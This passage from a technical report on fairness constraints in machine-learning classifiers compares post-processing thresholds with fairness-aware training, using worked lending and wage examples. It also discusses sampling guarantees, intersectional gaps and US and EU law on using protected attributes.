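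If the bank allows a gap of δ in approval rates, the same argument gives a minimum of 0.2 − δ. The bound doesn't apply to equalized odds, which a perfect predictor satisfies whatever the base rates are.

The bound limits the total error, not the error that parity adds. If a model is already wrong about 25% of each group, its error rates add up to 0.5, and the bound doesn't determine how much parity would add.

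### When the price is near zero

Requiring equal approval rates does not reduce accuracy if true repayment probabilities have the same distribution in both groups, because one threshold then gives both groups the same approval rate. Equal base rates are not enough. In an example from Xian and colleagues, a third of each group repays. The features identify the repayers in group A perfectly but do not help predict repayment in group B. The most accurate rule approves a third of A and nobody in B. The most accurate way to restore parity is to approve a random third of B, which raises that group's error from 1/3 to 4/9. If the groups are equally large, overall accuracy falls by about 5.6 percentage points.

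Enforcing parity can also preserve accuracy when base rates differ. Suppose everyone in group A repays and everyone in group B has a 50% chance of repaying. Approving all applicants gives parity, and no other rule makes fewer errors in either group.

In less artificial cases, parity reduces accuracy only slightly when many applicants are borderline, because reversing a decision for an applicant whose true probability of repaying is s lowers the expected number of correct decisions by |2s − 1|. Suppose two groups are equally large, their approval rates differ by 10 points, and thresholds of 0.55 and 0.45 close the gap. The bank reverses 5% of its decisions and loses at most 0.10 expected correct decisions per reversal, so accuracy falls by at most half a percentage point. Better information lowers the total error but can increase the accuracy lost to parity. If the bank knew for certain who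 would repay, every reversal would be a mistake, and closing the same gap would lower accuracy by 5 points.

A rule against using the group label can only raise the price, since it leaves the bank fewer rules to choose from.

### If the recorded outcomes are biased

All these calculations assume the bank's records are right. Suppose 60% of each group really repays, but the records list a third of group B's repayers as defaulters, perhaps because a collection agency logged late payments as defaults. The recorded base rates are then 0.6 and 0.4.

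A model that reproduces the records perfectly has a measured error rate of zero, although it rejects a third of group B's real repayers. A rule that approved exactly the real repayers would give both groups the same approval rate, but its error rate in group B would be 20% on the bank's test data. If the groups were the same size, parity would appear to lower overall accuracy by 10 points when it had actually raised it by 10.

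The bank can't count on such a gain, because it has to approve the right people in group B, and a model trained on the biased records may give them low scores. The records can also mask a real difference between groups, in which case the measured loss of accuracy is too low. The bank can't distinguish these situations by test accuracy, so it would have to check a sample of outcomes against another source.

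Equalized odds does not protect against this here, because it is calculated from the recorded outcomes. The model that reproduces the records satisfies it, since measured against those records its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in both groups.

### Correcting the scores a model has learned

When the true probabilities and group labels are known, correcting the outputs gives the most accurate rule possible under demographic parity, as the threshold formula showed. When the scores only approximate those probabilities, Xian and colleagues show that the corrected rule's error in yes/no decisions exceeds that of the best fair rule by at most twice the scores' average error. Scores that miss the true probability by 0.03 on average can therefore raise the error rate by up to 6 percentage points, though the increase is usually smaller.

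The correction is still the best use of the bank's scores under a weaker condition, which is that the scores are calibrated in each group. This means that 70% of the people in group A who score 0.7 repay, and likewise for every other score and for group B. If people in group B who score 0.40 repay half the time, approving one of them doesn't lower expected accuracy, but the threshold formula treats it as a loss of 0.20. The bank can fix this by fitting a separate map from scores to observed repayment rates for each group. Xian and colleagues suggest that this recalibration could raise accuracy, but they didn't test it.

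Calibrated scores can still be useless when approval rates must be equal. If the bank scores everyone in A at 0.6 and everyone in B at 0.4, its scores are perfectly calibrated. But if the groups are the same size, any rule that uses only these scores and approves both groups at the same rate is wrong half the time. With perfect foresight, the bank could equalize approval rates with an error rate of only 10%.

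An output correction has more sources of error when the group is unknown at prediction. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, derive a correction that uses a second model to estimate group membership. Its error bound grows with mistakes in that model, mistakes in the outcome probabilities, and noise from a limited sample.

### Woodworth's counterexample

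*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs a case in which correcting a trained model to satisfy equalized odds does very badly. Half of all loan applicants repay. The group label predicts repayment very well, since 95% of repayers belong to group A and 95% of defaulters to group B. A second feature, such as whether the applicant has savings, is slightly less predictive. In both groups, 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters have savings.

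When the two clues conflict, the group is the more reliable one. The most accurate classifier therefore approves everyone in A and nobody in B, with an error of 5%. Suppose the bank then adjusts these decisions to meet equalized odds. Everyone in a group has the same original decision, so the adjustment can only set one approval probability per group, and equalized odds requires the two probabilities to be equal. The result is a coin flip with an error of 50%. Approving everyone with savings would have met equalized odds exactly, with an error of 10%. The constraint itself therefore adds only 5 points of error, and the other 40 arise because the trained model's decisions don't reflect savings.

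The bank would have avoided this loss by keeping probabilities instead of decisions:

| Group | Savings | Probability of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.994 |
| A | no | 0.68 |
| B | yes | 0.32 |
| B | no | 0.006 |

Thresholds of 0.8 for group A and 0.2 for group B approve exactly the people with savings. Woodworth and colleagues accept that correcting a model's outputs is optimal when the model has learned the true probabilities. A model learns these if it minimises squared error and can take any form.

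In the second example, a linear model may use only one feature. It picks the group even when it is trained to minimise squared error, so its scores contain no information about savings. After correction, its squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.09 for a fair model that uses savings. Training under the fairness condition would avoid this, because the group label would no longer be useful. Woodworth and colleagues recommend training under an approximate constraint on half of the data, then correcting the remaining gap on the other half.

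### Cruz and Hardt's comparison

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, looked for such failures on real data and didn't find them. They used five tasks from a US census survey, such as predicting income or health insurance coverage, with 0.6 to 2.3 million people each. The fairness condition was equalized odds across four racial groups. They trained 1,000 models on each task, using 50 random settings for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. The fairness methods changed either the training data or the training itself. Variants with two groups and a sixth dataset brought the total to 11,000 models.

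They picked the model with the most accurate scores from each set of 1,000, without regard to fairness, and set group-specific thresholds for a range of tolerances. The chosen model matched or beat all the others at every tolerance on every dataset, within the margin of error.

Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier studies made thresholds look worse than they are, because those studies usually required exact equality between groups from thresholds but allowed other methods a gap. To allow thresholds a gap too, they use a linear program that picks a point on or below each group's ROC curve and lets the groups' true and false positive rates differ by at most a set tolerance. In one of their examples, a tolerance of 0.05 made random decisions unnecessary.

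Earlier studies also compared methods built on models of different quality. Suppose a fairness method reaches 80% accuracy with a gap of 0.05, and thresholds on an ordinary model reach 79% with the same gap. Cruz and Hardt would first "unprocess" both models by choosing the group thresholds that maximise accuracy with no fairness condition. If the fairness method's model reaches 84% and the ordinary one 82%, the first model has better scores, and thresholds on those scores may well beat 80%.

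The study's results sometimes favour fairness methods more than its conclusion suggests. On three of the five census tasks, a model trained with one of these methods produced the most accurate scores. A constraint can't improve on the best possible predictor, so the benefit must have come from learning better scores. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computing time may be one reason, since one method took about ten times as long to train as the plain model. They also cite research in which fairness constraints helped models learn about small subgroups from mislabelled data.

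The study doesn't show whether training through an output layer works better than post-processing. None of its methods trains through such a layer, and it includes no image or text data, for which networks have to learn their own features.

### When the timing makes no difference

For some models, correcting unfairness during training gives the same result as correcting it afterwards. In *FRAPPÉ*, Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023) prove this for generalized linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, trained with a fairness penalty. Their post-processing step applies the same penalty while keeping the new predictions close to the original model's. For every penalty weight, the training and post-processing objectives differ only by a constant.

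In linear regression this follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Take four employees who earn 27, 29, 21 and 23 dollars an hour and have 3, 5, 1 and 3 years of experience. The ordinary least-squares line predicts 25, 29, 21 and 25, with a mean squared error of 2. A flatter line predicts 25, 27, 23 and 25. Its mean squared distance from the ordinary predictions is 2, and its mean squared error is 2 + 2 = 4. Every other line's mean squared error also equals its mean squared distance from the ordinary predictions plus 2, so minimizing that distance also minimizes the error against the true wages.

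This correction can use every feature, whereas a group-specific threshold uses only the score and the group. In Woodworth's example, the correction could make the decision depend on savings again. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but Ţifrea and colleagues found similar trade-offs for the two approaches in experiments on several datasets. Post-processing did better when few people had a recorded group.

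The same four employees show when training through a layer differs from projecting afterwards. Suppose the first two belong to group A and the last two to group B, and the company wants equal mean predictions:

| Group | Years | True wage | Projected afterwards | Trained through the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| A | 5 | 29 | 27 | 26 |
| B | 1 | 21 | 23 | 24 |
| B | 3 | 23 | 27 | 26 |

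Within each group, a year of experience is worth one dollar. The ordinary model isn't given group membership, so it attributes part of the gap between the groups to experience and estimates that a year is worth two dollars. Projection removes the gap but keeps the inflated estimate, for a mean squared error of 10. A model trained through the layer learns the correct value and has an error of 9.

If the ordinary model had the group as a feature, it would also learn that a year is worth one dollar, and projecting its predictions would give exactly the last column. This always happens on the training data in linear regression with equal means. Training through the layer helps only when the ordinary model lacks the group label or otherwise cannot separate the group's effect from everything else.

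This agrees with part of what Troxell and colleagues found. The layer clearly outperformed projection in their image networks, which took only photographs as input, but its lead was negligible on their wage data, which included the groups as features. Their synthetic datasets fit less well, because the layer clearly outperformed projection there too.

### Results from 2026

Zhang and colleagues derived a training method and a post-processing method from the same formula for the best fair classifier. They prove that both approach the best possible trade-off between accuracy and fairness as the data grows and training improves. On two tabular datasets, they also trained a model until its unfairness fell below a set level and then post-processed it. This combination usually performed better than one method alone and worse than the other. It should have outperformed both if training had prepared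 the scores for later correction.

Three other comparisons favour post-processing in some settings:

- *Where to Intervene?* tested models trained on synthetic records, generated with added noise to protect people's privacy. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) concludes that post-processing was the most reliable approach, especially equalized odds correction and a method that changes decisions on borderline cases. A third post-processing method gave erratic results.
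- *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) tried 10,000 pairs of thresholds on a logistic regression for the Adult data. The best pairs clearly beat a method that balances accuracy and fairness during training. The paper chose the pairs on the test data, which favours thresholds, though probably only slightly with about 40,000 people.
- In *FairRF* (2026), the winner depended on the fairness measure. Reweighting the training data did best on demographic parity, post-processing did best on the average gap in true and false positive rates, and no method clearly won on equal opportunity.

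None of these results concerns training through an output layer. The evidence for adapting a model to its later correction comes mainly from the fairness layer and from GFB, which trains features for later thresholding.

### Reconciling the results

The studies differ in nearly everything that could affect the answer:

| Study | Data | Condition | Post-processing used for comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
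| Cruz and Hardt | tables | equalized odds | most accurate thresholds | thresholds matched or beat everything else |
| Sakata and Fukuchi | faces and tables | demographic parity | thresholds from the optimal formula | trained features helped, most clearly on CelebA |
| Troxell and colleagues | faces, tables and synthetic data | mostly equal mean outputs | nearest permitted predictions | training through the layer usually won |
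| Zhang and colleagues | tables, for the combined method | demographic parity and equalized odds | correction without group labels | combining the two rarely helped |

The kind of data probably explains part of the disagreement. On tabular data, boosted decision trees often produce scores close to the true probabilities, as Cruz and Hardt suggest, so further training adds little to a correction of those scores. A network trained on images has more freedom in what features it learns, so a fairness condition can influence them. Consistent with this, the gains from GFB were large on CelebA and small on Adult.

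The fairness layer's condition, equal mean logits, can be met without losing any accuracy. Among the six applicants in the section on projection, group 0 had logits of 2, 1 and 0, and group 1 had 3, −2 and −2.5. Raising the 3 to 7.5 gives both groups a mean of 1 without changing any decisions. This kind of adjustment works whenever each group contains an applicant whose logit the bank can move further in the direction of their current decision. So the condition itself doesn't reduce the number of correct decisions, and all the accuracy that projection loses is due to the method. A network trained through the layer may perform better partly because it learns such adjustments, which satisfy the condition without making decisions any more equal.

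The baseline has the same weakness. Projection minimises the change in the logits, regardless of how many decisions that change reverses. Cruz and Hardt compared their methods with thresholds chosen to minimise errors, which is a much harder standard.

A direct test would train the same network with and without the layer, choose thresholds for both networks' raw outputs that give the same gap in approval rates, and repeat this over several training runs. None of the four studies did this. Troxell and colleagues also leave open the theoretical question of when a layer should beat projection.

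For yes/no decisions on tabular data with known groups, applying thresholds to the most accurate model is the better default. For images, training with the fairness constraint in place looks promising, but its advantage over well-chosen thresholds is uncertain. For rankings, there may be little room for improvement, since SPOFR already came close to the highest achievable utility on its benchmarks.

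### Checks before choosing a method

1. Decide whether the condition applies to decisions, scores or exposure, and set the tolerance. If it applies to scores, calculate the gap in decisions too.
2. Compare the groups' recorded base rates. Under demographic parity, their difference minus the tolerance is the least that the two error rates can add up to.
3. Check a sample of recorded outcomes in each group against an independent source.
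4. Find out whether the finished system may use the group label. If it may not, test how well a second model can predict the group.
5. Train an accurate model without a fairness condition and check its calibration in each group. Recalibrate if necessary.
6. Measure AUC within each group. If it is close to 0.5, as for the classifier in Woodworth's example that used only the group, correcting the scores can't help and the model needs better features.
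7. Estimate the price by adding up |2s − 1| for everyone whose decision the best thresholds reverse, then dividing by the number of applicants.
8. Compare any fairness-aware training method with the most accurate thresholds, at the same tolerance and on new data. Unprocess both models to see whether one simply has better scores.
9. Repeat the comparison with several random seeds, and choose the more expensive method only if its lead is larger than the variation between runs.

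## What the guarantee covers and what it requires

An output constraint guarantees a fairness condition for a particular set of people, such as the sample a bank used to set its thresholds or the batch it is scoring. The bank usually cares about a wider population, and about more than one way of dividing it into groups. Most output constraints also need each person's group label at prediction time, and the law sometimes forbids using it.

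### From a sample to new applicants

Suppose the bank tests a finished rule on n_A new applicants from group A and n_B from group B. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 can stray from its true mean. For the gap between two approval rates, it implies that with at least 95% probability

|true gap − sample gap| ≤ √((1/n_A + 1/n_B) × ln(40)/2)

This formula assumes that the bank chose the rule before it saw the sample. FairBayes chooses its thresholds on the sample itself, and a pair of thresholds that shows no gap there may owe some of its success to luck. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers every possible threshold at once, so it still applies after such a choice, provided the model's weights come from other data. It gives a wider limit:

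√(ln(80)/(2n_A)) + √(ln(80)/(2n_B))

| People in A | People in B | Limit for a rule chosen beforehand | Limit for thresholds chosen on the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.030 |

With 10,000 people in each group, a bank that wants a true gap of at most 0.05 can choose thresholds with a sample gap of up to 0.02. With 100 in each group, even a sample gap of zero only shows that the true gap is probably below 0.30. Halving that limit takes four times as many people in both groups. If one group is larger than the other, adding people to the larger one hardly helps.

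These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are smaller. If both groups have a true approval rate of 50%, their approval rates in samples of 100 each will differ by about 0.056 on average, and in samples of 10,000 each by about 0.006. The same chance differences appear in any later audit, even if the rule has no true gap.

For equalized odds, each rate is estimated from fewer people. If 10% of a group's 1,000 applicants default, its false positive rate is estimated from 100 people. The bank also observes repayment only for people it lent to, so its records may not represent the people it turned down.

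### When the population or the labels are wrong

More data doesn't help if new applicants differ from old ones. Suppose a rule approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group, and half of each group repays. Both approval rates are then 50%. If a factory closure lowers group B's repayment rate to 30%, its approval rate falls to 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%. The rule now violates demographic parity by 12 percentage points. It still satisfies equalized odds, as long as the model's scores for repayers and for defaulters in each group have the same distributions as before.

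A shift in the features themselves can break either condition. The damage to demographic parity is limited, because replacing 10% of a group's applicants with different people changes its approval rate by at most 10 percentage points.

Rescaling and projection layers recalculate their correction for each batch, so their condition holds even when the data shift. The limits on batch size still apply, and equal mean scores still don't guarantee equal decision rates. The layer also doesn't check whether the model's scores still predict repayment. Stored thresholds and score distributions need regular checks against data from recent applicants.

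Wrong group labels cause a gap that the bank's own audit can't find. Suppose the two recorded groups are equally large, and 10% of the labels in each are wrong. The bank sets thresholds that give both recorded groups an approval rate of 50%:

| Recorded group | Approved among true members of A | Approved among true members of B | Approved overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 32% | 50% |
| B | 68% | 48% | 50% |

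The true members of A have an approval rate of 0.9 × 52% + 0.1 × 68% = 53.6%, and the true members of B have a rate of 46.4%. The real gap is 7.2 points, although the recorded gap is zero.

### Gaps between combinations of attributes

A projection layer can equalise mean scores by race and by gender and still leave large differences between, say, women of one race and women of another. Here is an example with two racial groups and equal numbers in each cell:

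| Cell | Mean score before | Mean score after |
|---|---|---|
| Men in A | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Women in A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Men in B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Women in B | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Before the projection, A's mean was 0.65 and B's was 0.55, and the means for men and women also differed by 0.1. Afterwards all four means are 0.6, so both conditions hold exactly. But men in A and women in B still score 0.2 higher than everyone else.

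The layer can't close this gap because its shift is the sum of one amount for race and one for gender. Such a shift never changes the difference between A's gender gap and B's. That difference was 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4 before the projection and is 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4 after. Thresholds that the bank tunes separately for each attribute can hide the same pattern in approval rates.

A developer can constrain every combination instead, but the number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added. The five attributes in the wage experiment by Troxell and colleagues have 2⁵ = 32 combinations. If the 1,200 employees were spread evenly, each combination would have about 37 people, and the limit for comparing two combinations under a rule chosen beforehand would be 0.31. A layer could equalise the 32 means on the current staff, but that would be weak evidence that the means will be equal among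 the next employees the company hires.

### Losing a decision while others in the group gain

Group fairness constrains totals, so a model can meet a fairness condition by approving one woman and rejecting another it would otherwise have approved. Kim, Yu and Kim (2023), in *Within-Group Fairness*, call this within-group unfairness. They compare a fair classifier with an unconstrained one and measure the share of each group that gained a positive decision and the share that lost one. Their basic condition requires the smaller of the two shares to be below a tolerance in every group.

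If women have the lower positive rate, the natural way to reach demographic parity is for some women to gain a positive prediction and some men to lose one. Kim and colleagues therefore define a stricter version that limits the share of women who lose a positive prediction and the share of men who gain one. They add it to the training loss as a second penalty, alongside the one for parity, so the developer has two weights to choose.

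They tested neural networks on the Adult income data, with 5,421 women and 10,860 men in the test set:

| Penalties in training | Women who gained | Women who lost | Men who gained | Men who lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity only | 350 | 13 | 86 | 945 |
| Parity and within-group fairness | 224 | 18 | 28 | 1,178 |

The extra penalty reduced changes in the wrong direction from 99 to 46. Accuracy was about the same, at 0.837 without the penalty and 0.839 with it. But all of the improvement was among men, and slightly more women lost a positive decision. Total positive predictions also fell, from 2,765 to 2,343. The unconstrained network had made 3,287. If a positive prediction meant a loan, many people would probably object more to the drop from 2,765 to 2,343 than to the 53 changes the penalty avoided.

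Some of these changes may have nothing to do with fairness. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) found that retraining an image classifier from a different random start changed roughly 7% of its decisions. The 99 people in the Adult experiment are only 0.6% of the test set, so retraining alone could explain their changes. Retraining is a less likely explanation on COMPAS, the dataset on reoffending, where the parity penalty moved about 14% of one group in the wrong direction. The extra penalty reduced this only to 12%.

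Kim and colleagues point out that if an output correction never reverses the order of scores within a group, nobody can fall behind a group member they were ahead of. Group-specific thresholds, plain rescaling, a single group shift and quantile matching all meet this condition, so by construction they do better than penalties on this measure.

The layer does not always preserve the order of scores within a group. Equalized odds often requires randomized decisions, which can reject someone and approve a lower-scoring member of the same group. A projection for several attributes preserves order only among people who share all of them, since two women of different races may get different shifts. Training through the layer can also reorder a group, because it changes the model's weights.

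A reordering isn't always unfair, though. The measure treats the unconstrained model's order as correct, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the data has no historical bias among members of the same group. If the original model ranked some women too low because it handled career breaks incorrectly, correcting their scores would count as within-group unfairness.

### Test scores and hiring in the United States

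US law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected characteristic) from disparate impact (using a neutral practice that disproportionately harms one group without sufficient justification). Output constraints reduce differences in outcomes by applying different formulas to different groups, so they can amount to disparate treatment even if their purpose is to reduce disparate impact.

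Hiring has the clearest prohibition. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 amended Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, to bar employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, using different cutoffs for them, or otherwise altering their results because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Lohaus and colleagues note that the ban applies even if the purpose is affirmative action.

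Before the ban, a public job-referral system used an output adjustment much like the ones in the earlier sections. According to the National Academies, it converted each applicant's raw aptitude test score into a percentile within the applicant's own group (black, Hispanic or other). Quantile matching starts with the same conversion. On one of the system's scales, a black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both ranked at the 70th percentile, so they had the same priority for referral.

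A hiring model's score seems likely to count as a test result when an employer uses it to screen applicants. If it does, the ban covers most of the methods here, because group thresholds are different cutoffs, and rescaling and projection adjust scores.

### Lending and the 2026 change to Regulation B

If groups A and B were races or sexes, the bank in this report's examples would also face a legal prohibition on considering them. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal law against discrimination in lending. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), a creditor may not consider race, color, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless another law permits or requires it. The 2026 amendments did not change the paragraph containing this rule.

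The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, issued the amendments. The official commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) allows a statistically sound credit-scoring system to use age, as long as age doesn't count against elderly applicants, but no other protected characteristic. A lender might therefore be able to use an age-specific threshold that favours older applicants, but not one for race or sex.

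The bank often wouldn't have the labels anyway. According to the FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* manual, lenders generally can't request them, with exceptions such as monitoring compliance. A lender may also use some of this information to test itself for discrimination, but not to judge an applicant's creditworthiness. So the bank may be able to measure a gap that it can't correct with group thresholds.

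The new rule took effect in July 2026 and also removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B. It states that ECOA doesn't provide for an "effects test", so a facially neutral lending practice doesn't violate the act merely because it affects groups differently. The rule makes an exception for neutral criteria that act as proxies for a protected characteristic, if the lender designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. This exception matters for methods that infer the group from other features.

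The new rule also forbids for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for special purpose credit programs. Regulation B allows these programs for people who would otherwise not get credit, and they could previously select participants by race or sex.

The change follows an executive order from April 2025, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. An executive order can't repeal a statute, and the CFPB acknowledges that the Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact claims in employment under Title VII and in housing under the Fair Housing Act. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) adds that state laws on disparate impact still apply. Mortgage lenders therefore still have a legal reason to measure gaps in outcomes, while lenders that offer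 only credit cards, car loans or personal loans have less reason under federal law.

The rule faces at least two lawsuits (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed one on 29 October 2026, according to a press release from their lawyers (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The plaintiffs want to restore the effects test and the earlier rules on credit programs. Even if they win, the separate ban on considering race or sex in a credit decision will remain.

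### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

The European Union is more permissive about correcting indirect discrimination, as Lohaus and colleagues note, but it restricts the data that a correction needs. Its data protection law treats ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, among others, as special categories. Sex and age are not on the list, so a system that adjusts only for these falls under the ordinary rules on personal data.

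The AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced that provision with Article 4a, which extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. According to the preamble to the law's formal text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), bias can also arise from how an organisation uses a system, and in systems outside the high-risk category. The preamble gives the example of a risk score for permit applications that keeps some groups from public services.

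The permission has strict conditions:

- The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, must be insufficient for the purpose.
- The organisation must secure the data, limit its re-use and keep other parties from accessing it.
- It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It must record why it needed the data.

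These conditions fit a penalty more easily than an output constraint. A developer can train with a penalty, check the result and delete the labels, but a group threshold needs a label for every future applicant. A bank might argue that it complies because each decision is a new correction and it deletes the label afterwards, but Article 4a doesn't settle this. Strict necessity is another obstacle, since a regulator could ask why the bank didn't use a method that needs labels only in training.

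Article 4a also covers only data processing. Whether a bank may then apply different thresholds to different ethnic groups depends on equality law.

### Penalised networks that infer the group

A penalised network doesn't take the group label as an input, so it seems to avoid disparate treatment. Lohaus and colleagues tested whether such networks infer the group from other features and then treat the groups differently.

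Researchers trained image classifiers on CelebA, using nine attributes such as "smiling", "young" and "male". For each of the 72 ordered pairs of attributes, they trained a network to predict the first, with a penalty for unequal rates of positive predictions across groups defined by the second, the protected attribute. They repeated this with 12 penalty weights, then trained a linear classifier to recover the protected attribute from the network's last layer. In 71 of the 72 cases, a stronger penalty tended to make the attribute easier to recover, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. With "attractive" as the target and gender as the protected attribute, the linear classifier's accuracy reached 98%.

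This shows that the network represents gender but not that its decisions depend on it. To test that, Lohaus and colleagues built a network with two outputs, or heads. One head, f, predicts the target and the other, g, predicts the group as a number near 0 or 1. They then combined the heads:

f + a₁ × g + a₂

If g is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, then with a₁ = 0.82 and a₂ = −0.41 the model approves members of A with f above 0.41 and members of B with f above −0.41. These are the same group-specific thresholds as in the earlier example, except that the network infers the group. Both heads are weighted sums of the same last-layer values, so the developer can merge them into a single head. The merged network has the same architecture as a penalised one, so inspecting its structure would not reveal the adjustment.

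With suitable values of a₁ and a₂, the combination reproduced the penalised network's decisions about as well as retraining it from a new random start did. Lohaus and colleagues then replaced each person's g with the median value for the other group. For the fairest networks, this changed up to 30% of decisions, compared with roughly 7% from retraining alone. When the penalty had barely reduced the gap, as in one test on smiling, the swap changed few decisions and the result was inconclusive.

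Menon and Williamson's optimal rule for decisions without group labels predicts this, because its thresholds depend on each person's probability of belonging to a group. A penalised network that comes close to that rule must act as if it estimates group membership.

Penalties were also less reliable than the merged heads. Lohaus and colleagues required an 80% reduction in the gap on eight tasks, and on seven of them none of the 12 penalty weights achieved it. The merged heads achieved it on all eight, with accuracy close to that of thresholds based on the true group labels. A developer can therefore get much of the control that group thresholds offer without needing group labels at prediction time, at least for photographs in which the group is easy to see. On loan records that reveal less about the group, the second head would make more mistakes and the correction would work less well.

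### Whether the two approaches are equivalent

Lohaus and colleagues argue that some penalised networks are unlawful in US employment, education and housing. They reason that treating people differently based on their inferred race or sex can be disparate treatment, and that the merged network does this by design. Because the relevant legal tests concern systematic behaviour, they argue that the same behaviour in a penalised network also counts as disparate treatment. They limit this conclusion to some methods on some datasets, and favour changing the law to permit fairness methods.

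The last step is the weakest, because the swap changes an input that the reconstruction has and the penalised network lacks. The reconstruction also disagrees with the network about as often as a retrained network does, so the researchers can't identify a particular person who lost a decision because of gender. The text of the 1991 ban is also easier to apply to an employer that explicitly uses two cutoffs than to one whose penalised network applies the same formula and cutoff to everyone.

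Since the 2026 rule, that difference protects lenders less, and removing the label from a model's inputs doesn't make the model legally safe. The rule's exception for proxies depends on intent, and a training penalty for unequal approval rates is written evidence that the lender meant to change outcomes by group. The amended text doesn't mention training losses, so it is unclear whether a set of ordinary features becomes a proxy when a lender trains on them with such a penalty. A second model that guesses race to adjust the threshold fits the exception much more clearly, so the two approaches aren't legally equivalent.

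Whether a loss penalty is morally better than group-specific thresholds depends on the objection to thresholds. If it is wrong for a person's race or gender to affect a decision at all, a network that infers the group because of a penalty is no better than a threshold, and may be worse because the adjustment is hidden. An applicant can learn that the bank's cutoff for her group is 0.4 and dispute it, but she can't easily find out how a penalty changed the thousands of weights behind her score.

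Inferring group membership also misclassifies some people. Lohaus and colleagues describe earlier work in which a classifier used hair length as a proxy for gender. Such a model gives a woman with short hair the correction meant for men, although she may have faced the same disadvantages as other women. With recorded labels, everyone in the group gets the same correction unless the records are wrong.

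An output layer that uses group labels to make decisions requires collecting and storing people's race, religion or sexual orientation. This data could leak or be used for another purpose later, so someone who accepts group-based correction may still object to collecting it. A loss penalty requires labels only for the people in the training data, which is a moral advantage even if the finished network makes nearly the same decisions.
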